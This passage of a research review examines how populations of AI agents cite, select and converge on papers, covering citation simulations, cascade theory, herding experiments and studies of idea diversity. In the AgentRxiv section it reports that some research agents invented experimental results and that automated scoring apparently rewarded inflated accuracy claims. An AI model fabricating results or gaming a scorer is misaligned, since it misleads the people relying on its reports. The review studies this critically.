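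All eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still concentrated their citations. The 12 most-cited papers received between 23 and 30 per cent of all citations, depending on the model. Random choice from the same lists would have given them 15.6 per cent. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared about 30 times. The models largely agreed about which papers to favour, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. This agreement was not herding, because no model saw what the others had chosen.

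The researchers then tested whether the models were recognising famous papers by their wording. Other models rewrote every title and abstract, and GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed. Its preferences on the four cleanest rewrites correlated with those on the originals at 0.96 or higher after correction for noise. When the researchers moved abstracts to different records, the preferences moved with the text. Models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. They may have learned this preference from human citation habits, or they may associate the same features with citable papers. A preference for certain content is different from a preference for high citation counts. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, so the test included no classics.

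Eight human experts completed 53 of the same prompts, and their combined choices were almost indistinguishable from random. This doesn't show that they were better judges, because their tastes may have differed or they may have seen little reason to prefer one paper to another. One person also did most of the work.

In a second stage, eight of the models wrote 120 new papers per round, which joined the pool. The lists stayed random, so a citation never made a paper easier to find. By the last round, the models cited a real paper 63 per cent of the times they saw one, up from 33 per cent at the start. The rate for AI-written papers stayed around 30 per cent. But real papers had become so rare that they received only 15.6 per cent of all citations.

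Competition explains part of the rise, because the same real paper did better in lists that happened to include fewer other real papers. In the model with the strongest effect, it did about 3 percentage points worse for each additional real paper. The models also agreed less about the AI-written papers (the correlation between their preferences was 0.20) than about the real ones (0.68). Shared preferences may therefore have less effect in an archive of AI-written papers than these tests on human work suggest.

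### CiteAgent

Alemohammad and colleagues kept the search results random, which cut the link between past citations and future visibility. Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, built a simulation, CiteAgent, that includes this link. Its agents play human authors, and the purpose is to study human citation. Each run starts from a real citation network, and each round stands for about five days:

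1. The system adds new authors, typically 20, with invented nationalities, institutions and expertise.
2. Each lead author picks collaborators from a recommended list, discusses ideas with them and drafts a paper.
3. The lead author writes search queries. For each one, the search engine finds the 20 papers closest in meaning and puts the most-cited ones first.
4. The author sees about 20 papers from the combined results and chooses references from them.

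Ji and colleagues tested whether the resulting networks follow a power law, as human citation networks often do. In a power law, the share of papers with $k$ citations is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, so most papers have few citations and a few, called hubs, have very many. The networks grown from two collections of computer science papers fitted this pattern closely. In a smaller collection on language-model agents, the network produced by GPT-3.5 did not fit well, but those produced by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B fitted better.

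The networks may not be as unequal as human ones. Two networks can both follow a power law and have very different Gini coefficients, because the exponent $\alpha$ determines how much the hubs dominate. One of the larger networks also began with 2,997 real papers and ended with 5,000 in total, so real citations partly explain its shape. But they weren't the only cause, because the pattern also appeared when the researchers randomised the starting networks.

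The most useful results come from two tests that each removed one part of the setup. In the first, the search engine picked 20 papers at random from 100 relevant ones instead of favouring highly cited papers. In the second, it still favoured highly cited papers but hid the citation counts from the agents. Random search made the largest hubs smaller and weakened the power-law fit with all three models. Hiding the counts had less effect on the fit, weakening it with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B but making little difference with GPT-3.5.

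In CiteAgent, the order of search results matters more than the agents' reaction to citation counts, which suggests that cumulative advantage is a larger cause of inequality than herding. The experiment doesn't separate the two completely, because the search engine still favored popular papers when the counts were hidden. No version removed both influences to show how much inequality the models' learned preferences would produce alone. Ji and colleagues also ran each version only three times, with models that are now old. The two more capable models reacted more to citation counts, which is a reason to repeat the test with current models.

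### The same curve from different causes

A realistic citation curve is weak evidence that the agents cite for the same reasons people do. The best-known explanation for power laws is preferential attachment, in which a paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to the citations it already has. But researchers have also explained power laws by differences in papers' age and timeliness. CiteAgent's designers chose a search engine that favours cited papers, so they built in some of the resemblance to human citation networks.

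In human science, papers from leading countries get more citations than similar work from elsewhere, which looks like deference to national reputation. CiteAgent reproduced this statistical pattern, but its leading countries could have gained simply because they had more papers to cite. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in a network they generated where a country's chance of a citation depended only on how many papers it had already produced. The pattern disappeared when they assigned countries at random. Hiding authors' names and countries from the agents did not reliably make citations more equal between countries.

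Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, found a similar problem with real reference lists. They mapped which references cited one another in each of GPT-4o's lists from the 10,000-paper experiment and in each human list. A classifier using only the structure of these citation networks could tell GPT-4o's lists from the human ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier that also used the meaning of the titles was right 93 per cent of the time, so the lists differed much more in content than in structure. A repeat with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same pattern.

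### AgentRxiv

The agents in CiteAgent didn't run experiments, so the simulation can't show whether building on earlier papers leads to better science. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested this with a preprint server for AI laboratories. Each laboratory was a team of agents with roles such as PhD student and professor. The team looked for prompting methods that would improve GPT-4o mini's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For every new paper, the laboratory read five earlier papers by agents and five from the human literature.

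Over the course of 40 papers, one laboratory raised the best score from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent. Without access to the archive of the agents' papers, progress stalled at just under 74 per cent after about ten papers. Three more runs of the single-laboratory design averaged 77.4 per cent, so the benefit of the archive was probably not due to chance.

The benefit of having several laboratories is less certain. Three laboratories sharing one archive reached 79.8 per cent, but they wrote 120 papers at a cost of about $280, while the single laboratory wrote 40 for $92. The extra 1.6 points amount to eight problems, and 120 attempts give more chances of a lucky score than 40.

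AgentRxiv's search tool ranks papers by how close they are in meaning to the query and ignores citations. Early papers can still have an advantage. If one early method leads to three follow-ups with similar abstracts, those papers could together fill four of the five places on a later agent's reading list. Some papers did follow others closely. For example, "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2" revised an earlier method of the same name. The parallel laboratories also sometimes repeated one another's experiments. Schmidgall and Moor say the better discoveries they inspected were mainly variations on existing algorithms.

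This doesn't prove that later work concentrated on early results. The reported results don't show how often agents cited each paper or whether their methods became more alike over time, and a single narrow goal would push laboratories towards similar methods even without an archive. Any such concentration would be more harmful if the early results were false. Some agents invented experimental results, and Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the automated scoring of drafts rewarded papers that claimed higher accuracy. The two researchers checked the code by hand before reporting any score.

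### The missing citation record

The largest simulation so far is *Science Utopia?* (2026), with 5,000 simulated researchers at 1,000 institutions over ten years. Across three such worlds, 308 of 75,661 citations, or 0.4 per cent, went to the citing agent's own work, so self-citation can't explain why citations were unequal. Agents might cite themselves more if it brought rewards. Dogah's proposed h-index for agents would limit those rewards by giving a citation a tenth of its normal weight if it comes from the same agent or from another agent linked to the same person.

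Simulated researchers in a designed academic system are a poor substitute for AI authors in a working archive, but no one seems to have measured citations among a large population of such authors over a long period. ASCollab had only sixteen agents, and the newer venues have mostly published counts of agents, posts and comments. To find the cause of any inequality in citations, researchers would need to know not only who cited whom but also, for each citation, which papers the search tool had shown, in what order, and what counts the agent could see at the time.

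## Do AI agents follow one another's choices?

A citation record shows which papers agents chose, but not what they would have chosen without seeing earlier choices. Experiments can test this by showing the earlier choices to some agents and hiding them from others. Several groups ran experiments on social influence in 2025 and 2026, using papers, songs, exam questions and peer reviews. The best explanation of the danger is a theory from the early 1990s, in which following the crowd is reasonable for each individual but can lead the whole group to the wrong choice.

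### How a cascade starts

The theory comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and a similar model Abhijit Banerjee published the same year. In both models, people see what others chose but not the private evidence, or signal, behind each choice.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use peer review as an example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has some reason to think less of it. If that referee also rejects it, a referee at a third journal has more reason to think less of it, although the second rejection may have been based largely on the first.

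The same reasoning applies to AI agents choosing between papers A and B. Suppose A is better, each agent's signal is right 70 per cent of the time, and an agent flips a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first agent has only its own signal, so it picks A with probability 0.7.
2. The second agent makes the same choice if its signal agrees with the first agent's pick. Otherwise the two signals cancel out and it flips a coin. After a first pick of A, it therefore picks A with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85.
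3. Both agents pick A with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both pick B with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they disagree, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

If the first two agents agree, the third should copy them whatever its own signal. Suppose the first two picked A and the third agent's signal favours B. Two picks of A are 0.595/0.195, or about 3.1, times as likely if A is the better paper, while a signal for B is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if B is the better paper. The combined evidence slightly favours A, so the third agent picks A but is only 57 per cent sure. Its pick reveals nothing about its signal, so the fourth agent and everyone after it are in the same position as the third.

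When the first two agents disagree, the next two get the same chance to start a cascade. After ten agents, the probability that none has started is only 0.21⁵, or about 0.04 per cent. For signals with accuracy $p$, the probability that the group ends up in the wrong cascade is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

At $p = 0.7$, the probability that a cascade is wrong is 0.195/0.79, or about 25 per cent. An agent that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so following the cascade reduces errors a little.

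The later choices in a cascade add no evidence. If the first two agents pick A and 98 others follow them, the score of 100 to 0 is no stronger evidence for A than a score of 2 to 0. This also makes a cascade easy to break. An agent whose signal favours B and is right 80 per cent of the time would choose B, because its evidence for B is 4 to 1 and the other 100 agents' evidence for A is about 3 to 1.

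*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), compares groups in which people see only their predecessors' choices with groups in which they also see the private information behind those choices. With that information, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right choice. An archive of reports with their data and code is closer to the second case, while a counter beside a title shows later agents only the choices.

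### Copies have little private evidence

The model assumes that each person's signal contains something new. Copies of one AI model that read the same abstracts hardly meet this condition, because they have the same training and their choices differ mainly through randomness in how they generate answers. If the AI model overrates a paper, most of its copies will too.

A rational copy that knew this would nearly ignore the counter. The count could help it average out the randomness in single answers, but this would only bring it closer to the model's usual preference, which may be wrong. Copies that follow the count strongly are therefore herding for a reason other than the one in the theory. They may have learned from human writing that popular things tend to be good, or may treat the count as a hint about what the user wants.

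Cascade theory fits better when agents have different evidence. In ASCollab, for example, each agent ran its own analyses, so the others could learn something new from its choices.

### A thousand agents choose what to read

Chupilkin tested 1,000 copies of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, in random order and without author names. It could choose to read any number of them in full, including none. Each agent made one decision and had no memory of the other agents' decisions.

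The design follows Music Lab. The agents belonged to ten communities of 100, and within each community they chose papers one after another. In the five social communities, a number beside each paper showed how many earlier agents in that community had selected it, while agents in the five independent communities saw no such number.

| | Independent | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Average selections per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
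| Papers selected at least once in the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Average number of papers selected in one community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average total variation between communities | 0.073 | 0.106 |

Every social community had fewer selections and a higher Gini than every independent one. The Gini could not reach 1 because no agent could pick a paper twice. If all the agents in a social community had picked the same 14 papers, it would have been about 0.88. The social communities' Ginis were close to that, but each community selected more than 50 different papers, so its agents did not all choose the same list.

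The favourites were mostly papers that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would have chosen anyway. The rankings of papers by total selections in the social and independent conditions had a correlation of 0.953, and every agent in both conditions selected one particular paper. The counter mainly reduced selections of the less popular papers. On average, 80 per cent of selections went to 13.2 papers in a social community, compared with 22.6 in an independent one.

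This makes the higher Gini harder to interpret. Agents that see a counter may become more selective, and Chupilkin suggests that they may also infer a norm from the community's choices. To check whether shorter lists explained the result, he deleted selections at random until every community had the same number. The Gini coefficients hardly changed, while the gap in total variation shrank from 0.033 to 0.020. However, a more selective agent would drop the papers it was least sure about rather than random ones, and those are also the papers on which copies disagree. Dropping them would raise the Gini even if no agent chose a paper because others had.

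The persistence of early luck is better evidence of copying. Chupilkin compared each paper's selection rate among the first ten agents with its rate among the other ninety, after adjusting for the paper's overall popularity and the community's selectivity. An early lead of 10 percentage points predicted a later lead of 3.09 points in the social communities, but only 0.19 points in the independent ones. Most of the early lead still disappeared, and the differences between communities shrank as more agents chose, so the effect fell well short of a runaway process.

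### An arbitrary head start

In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave some papers false popularity. He randomly picked 20 papers from those that between 10 and 70 per cent of the independent agents had selected. He then set up ten pairs of new communities with ten agents each. In one community of each pair, a random half of the 20 papers started with five selections and the other half with none. In the other community, the two halves swapped starting counts. All 114 papers remained available, and the other 94 started with no selections.

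Agents selected papers 60.00 per cent of the time when the papers had a head start and 14.45 per cent of the time when the same papers did not, a difference of 45.55 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90). The difference was positive in all ten pairs. It did not shrink over the ten agents, and was 43.40 points among the first five and 47.70 among the last five.

Shared preference can't explain this result, because the same papers appear on both sides of the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly responds to popularity. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over to a real archive:

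- The first agent in each community saw ten papers with five selections each and 104 with none, including papers that nearly every copy would normally choose. A community would be very unlikely to produce such a pattern by itself, and it may have looked like a strong recommendation.
- The papers were ones on which the model was undecided. A head start would probably do less for a paper that almost every copy likes or almost none does.
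- The difference combines a gain for the papers with a head start and any loss for the ones left at zero.
- Ten agents make a very short history. A false lead might wear off over hundreds of choices, or it might grow.

Both experiments used one model at a low reasoning setting. The agents also never read the papers they chose, so a longer list didn't mean more work. Human readers use popularity partly to save time, and agents might depend on it more if they had to read the papers and could read only a limited amount.

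It is also unclear whether following the counter led to worse choices, because every paper had passed the same journal's review and the experiment did not measure which were best. The agents' choices correlated with citation counts at 0.288 in the independent condition and 0.243 in the social one, and with downloads at 0.044 and 0.027. The counter did not bring the agents' choices closer to what human researchers cited and downloaded, but citations and downloads are weak measures of quality for papers less than two years old.

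### Thirteen models and 48 songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers more models but uses songs. It tested 13 models with 12,960 agents each. The researchers created 48 new songs with an AI music generator, so no model could know them from training. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

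Every model had one independent world and sixteen social ones. Agents in all the social worlds saw how many recommendations each song had, at both stages. In eight of those worlds the titles were in random order ("weak influence"), and in the other eight the most popular songs came first ("strong influence"). To measure how far a world moved from the model's independent taste, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

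$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is a song's share of recommendations in the social world and $q_i$ is its share in the independent one. It is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Their average divergence was about nine times that of the human participants in Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. For 12 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

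In 15 of the 16 social worlds in Music Lab, people's choices matched the independent ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the AI agents, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The agents' choices might still have moved closer to the independent ranking in longer runs.

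The comparison with people is loose because people in Music Lab listened to the songs and could try as many as they liked, while the agents had to pick exactly four by title. A title gives little idea of a song, so the count was probably the most useful information at that stage. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 titles, the effects shrank but the pattern across models remained.

Sorting the list increased the divergence for 12 of the 13 models, although most models showed little preference for titles near the top when they saw no counts. The prompt also told agents that the order reflected popularity, which may have made the counts seem more important. In CiteAgent, by contrast, the order helped determine which papers an agent saw at all. Any search of an archive with millions of papers has to leave most of them out, so the ordering effect in CiteAgent is likely to matter more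 there.

### Do better models follow less?

More capable models followed the crowd less in the song experiment. The correlation between a model's score on a general benchmark and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, with the latter just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as much.

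*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a 2026 position paper, suggests the opposite. It reports that in chains of agents assessing applications, models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost no errors. The paper attributes this to a cascade from the first agent's decision. But copies of one large model could agree that often without influencing one another, if they all read the application in the same way. The song experiment is better evidence because it includes an independent baseline for every model.

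Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5, responded strongly to Chupilkin's false counts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the low reasoning setting, the unusual starting pattern or something else caused this. Running the head-start test at several reasoning settings would help to find the cause.

### Agents that give up right answers

Exam questions have correct answers, unlike choices between papers or songs, so researchers can use them to test whether following others makes agents more accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put agents in groups of three. Each agent answered a question alone, then read the other two agents' answers and reasoning and answered again, for two rounds. The groups combined GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are now old and fairly weak models.

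The researchers compared majority votes taken before and after a debate, for ten combinations of models on three sets of questions. Accuracy was lower after the debate in 21 of the 30 cases. It fell for all ten combinations on common-sense questions, but rose for six of them on school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40 to 28 per cent, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on general-knowledge questions. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, especially those for three copies of GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on each set.

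Agents that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is clearer evidence of harm than this imbalance, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. If 80 per cent of initial answers are correct and all agents are equally likely to switch, four times as many right answers as wrong ones will change.

An agent with a correct answer was most likely to give it up when neither of the other two agents agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but this did not make them significantly less likely to give up correct answers.

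In a debate, an agent may change its answer because an argument persuades it or because others disagree with it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small open models answered 2,500 questions alone, then answered again after seeing short messages from six simulated peers. The messages gave an answer but no reasons, so a persuasive argument could not explain a changed answer.

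Models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers in the baseline condition, where three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This rose to 62.9 per cent when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5 per cent of their mistakes, up from 32.7 per cent in the baseline.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because the right answer already had the most support in the baseline. Unanimous agreement on it was therefore a smaller change than unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder, too. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right. It gave up 95.5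 per cent of its right answers when all the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2 per cent of its mistakes when all of them were right. Gemma 2 9B mostly ignored its peers, giving up 18.4 per cent of its right answers and correcting only 5.0 per cent of its mistakes.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

In peer review, another reviewer's report is the nearest equivalent to the peers' messages. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues released on 3 December 2026. They had eight models from different families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences.

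When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Reviews that helped the models notice real problems should have moved their ratings towards the human ones, if the human ratings track quality. The result suggests that the models were adjusting to one another without becoming more accurate.

Wei and colleagues also had nine AI adjudicators decide whether to accept each paper. When they read AI-written reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most rejected it when they read the original human reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2 per cent of submissions with AI reviews and 5.8 per cent with human ones.

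The extra disagreements should not be counted as errors. The conferences had based their decisions partly on the same human reviews, so an adjudicator that read them was much more likely to reach the same decision. King and Worthington's results also suggest that AI reviews may now be better than human ones, so some of the papers that only the AI reviews supported may have deserved acceptance.

The nine adjudicators may not have followed one another either. They read the same reviews, so an omission in those reviews could mislead all of them. Even combined, the eight AI reviews left out between 33 and 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. Unanimity among the adjudicators is weak evidence if they all depend on the same incomplete information.

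*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example of how little a panel's agreement can show. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the nominees. This 60 per cent success rate doesn't show how many acceptable papers the panel missed. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, 30 were nominated by the first reviewer only, 30 by the second only and 6 by both. If the first two reviewers noticed these papers independently, all three missed about 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers, so the panel found about 120 of 270, or 44 per cent. If the two tend to notice the same papers, the panel missed more and found a smaller share. To get a direct estimate, the conference would have to ask experts to check some of the papers that no AI reviewer nominated.

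### Conventions

Sometimes agents have a good reason to match others even if no option is better than another. For example, researchers who share an archive benefit from using the same names and benchmarks. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat this kind of benefit as a separate cause of uniform behaviour, because it can keep everyone on the same choice without anyone learning from the others.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had agents play a naming game, where pairs repeatedly try to pick the same name. The populations settled on shared names without central instruction. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents started with no preference among them, so testing one agent alone would not have predicted the group's bias. A small committed minority could overturn an established convention.

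Critics argued that the models might have known the game from their training data, and that its rules made some of the agents' later choices trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how AI populations behave in a standard experiment on conventions, and that the critics overlook the collective bias and the tipping points. The experiment shows that a group of agents can develop a preference that none of them had at the start, but it doesn't show that research agents would settle on bad methods.

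### When following others makes sense

Agents that follow one another may often be right to do so. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that people learn from others because others often know something useful. If six independent peers are each right 70 per cent of the time and all pick the same one of two answers, they are right more than 99 per cent of the time, so an agent that disagrees with them should change its answer.

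Six copies that all make the same mistakes, however, are right only 70 per cent of the time even when they are unanimous. With the average rates from Qu and colleagues, this would not be enough. Suppose an agent is right 70 per cent of the time alone, and its unanimous peers are right with probability $q$, whether or not the agent is. Leaving out the rare cases where an agent changes its answer against its peers' advice, following them improves accuracy only if

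$$0.3 \times q \times 0.515 > 0.7 \times (1-q) \times 0.629,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 0.74. The left side is the share of questions on which peers correct a mistake, and the right side is the share on which they cause one. Six independent peers would easily pass this threshold, but six identical ones with 70 per cent accuracy would not.

The important question, then, is whether agents can tell informative choices from uninformative ones, and none of these experiments tests this properly. Chupilkin's agents could not know that the starting counts were arbitrary, and his papers had no known order of quality. In the song experiment, the standard was the model's own taste. The exam questions had right answers, but the peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment were scripted, and the models had no information about how reliable those peers were.

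A better test would give each agent its own data on a question with a known answer, such as the results of a different simulated experiment. The researchers would know how reliable each agent's data were and could calculate how much weight it should give to earlier choices. They would then show the same counts with different true explanations:

- For some agents, the counts would come from others who had chosen independently with their own data. Following them would usually be sensible.
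- For others, the counts would come from copies that had all read the same data. A large count should then have little more influence than a single choice.
- For the rest, the counts would be random, and the agents would know it. They should ignore them.

If agents responded about equally in all three cases, they would be reacting to popularity itself. If they responded only when the choices carried information, following would be a reasonable strategy, though it could still start a cascade toward a wrong answer. To measure that harm, the researchers could compare the accuracy of the last agents to choose with that of agents working alone and that of an answer based on all the data combined.

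## Is convergence caused by influence or by identical models?

Chupilkin's independent agents all chose the same paper without seeing a popularity count. Agreement across a whole population may therefore come from influence or a shared preference, and several comparisons help to tell the two apart.

The most direct test is to run the same agents in isolation and then connected. Isolated agents can't influence one another, so any similarity between them must come from the model, the prompt or the papers they were given. If the agents are more alike when connected, the connection is responsible for the increase. Connection can also make agents less alike, as in ASCollab, where isolated agents duplicated more of one another's findings than connected agents did.

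Another test replaces the copies of one model with several different models, still isolated from each other. Any gain in variety comes from differences between the models. The similarity that remains may come from shared training data. Some models may also have trained on text written by other models, a kind of influence that predates the experiment.

Random changes to what agents see, such as Chupilkin's false head starts, give the cleanest evidence of influence, because the model and the task stay the same. But they don't measure how alike the agents were to begin with.

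### 219,655 ideas without a reputation system

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of isolated agents. Tang and Yang gave agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for one new research idea. They used five frameworks: a single prompt, AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and their own version of Co-Scientist. The agents ran on four small open models and GPT-5.4, and produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. In some runs agents could talk to each other, but they never saw the output of other runs.

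Tang and Yang compared ideas with human papers by having a language model extract the research question and method from each. They then turned these into vectors and measured the distances between them.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two items in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
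| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, a proxy for impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than the human papers the agents had started from, and the gap appeared in every field except mathematics. Herding between runs can't explain this, since no run could follow another. An archive filled by these agents would therefore look as if they had copied one another, even if none of them had read it.

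Mixing models made the ideas only slightly more varied. The average distance was about 0.55 between ideas from the same model and 0.570 between ideas from different models, an increase that closes less than half of the gap to the human papers. Mixing frameworks gave almost the same figure, 0.572. Most of the narrowness was therefore common to all the models, or came from the task.

The task probably contributed to the convergence. An idea that blends five papers tends to be closer to the middle of a research area than the papers are. In one example, five frameworks running the same model received the same five papers on graph neural networks. They proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN, which all build on the random walks or polynomial methods in those papers. Human researchers given the same abstracts and instructions might also have produced a narrow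 set of ideas, but the study had no human comparison group.

The second measure has a similar problem. The human papers in that comparison only had to cite one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, while the agents were given all five. Agents with a search tool moved further away than the single prompt did (0.313 to 0.382, against 0.265). In another analysis, only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent had a new method. These figures have no human equivalent for comparison, but they suggest that the agents mostly looked for new methods to answer existing questions.

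I would put less weight on the other two rows.

Coverage of next year's keywords measures how closely ideas match the direction human research took, and a truly original idea would miss those keywords too. The AI citation score is the average for the 20 most similar human papers, while the main results describe the human score as the papers' own citations. A paper's neighbours predict its citations only weakly (correlation about 0.16). The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than the score for any of the five frameworks (0.411 to 0.427), so the size of the gap depends on how the results are averaged.

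GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, had no clear gap in citation score, but its ideas had the lowest breadth of any model's, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Tang and Yang could afford only 2,400 runs with it, all on papers from 2022.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar answers across a wider range of models, though their questions were not about science. They asked models 100 open-ended questions, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. They could not determine the cause, but suggest shared data or training on synthetic text as possible causes.

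These numbers need a baseline. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) went back to the original answers and found that even pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

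Some convergence remained after this correction. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. People might choose the river nearly as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

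The choice of cutoff also affects a well-known early result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had an agent generate 4,000 research ideas per topic and found that only about 200, or 5 per cent, were not duplicates. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. This rule becomes stricter as the list grows. If one in a thousand pairs of different ideas passed the cutoff by chance, an idea compared with 1,000 earlier ones would have a 63 per cent chance of being called a duplicate. The real share of distinct ideas may therefore have been higher than 5 per cent, although the model clearly repeated itself a lot.

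Expert reviewers gave individual ideas from the same system an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for ideas by human researchers. A reviewer who sees one idea at a time can't tell that the system has produced it many times before.

### Do stronger models or different prompts explore more widely?

Newer models don't reliably explore more widely. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' first ideas were more alike than people's, and that the gap roughly doubled with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that when models were given the research context that preceded each real paper, their ideas covered a much narrower range of research taste than the papers' ideas did.

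Changing the prompt can greatly affect how varied a model's ideas are. In *A Cognitive Framework*, giving each copy the persona of an ordinary person made the copies' first ideas slightly more varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

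The clearest example in research comes from Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring concepts and asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for novel but feasible combinations of three. Each model produced 300 combinations in separate calls, then another 300 in a single call where it could see its own list. To measure variety they used the Vendi score, which converts the similarities between ideas into an effective number of distinct ones:

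$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, divided by the number of ideas. $V$ is 1 if all 300 ideas are identical, 2 if they form two equal groups of identical ideas with nothing in common between the groups, and 300 if no two ideas overlap.

Claude's 300 separate answers had a Vendi score of 56.5, which rose to 197.9 when it could see a list of its earlier ideas. Gemini's score rose from 97.4 to 182.7. The list made the output much more varied because the model could use it to avoid repeating itself. In Chupilkin's experiment, access to earlier choices had the opposite effect, perhaps because a list of existing ideas shows an agent what is already taken, while a popularity count looks like a recommendation.

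The calls were separate, so neither Claude nor Gemini could see the other's choices. Claude used 286 distinct pairs of concepts and Gemini used 418, and the reported overlap implies that 73 pairs appeared in both sets. If both had picked pairs at random from the 273 concepts, they would have shared about three. Some of the excess is reasonable, since many random pairs make no sense together.

Artiles and colleagues also built a sampler that looks for coherent combinations that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. It reached a Vendi score of 225.2. Human experts rated ten of its ideas and ten of Claude's, and both sets averaged 4.03 for quality, so wider exploration did not reduce quality in this small test.

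### Discussion can narrow a group too

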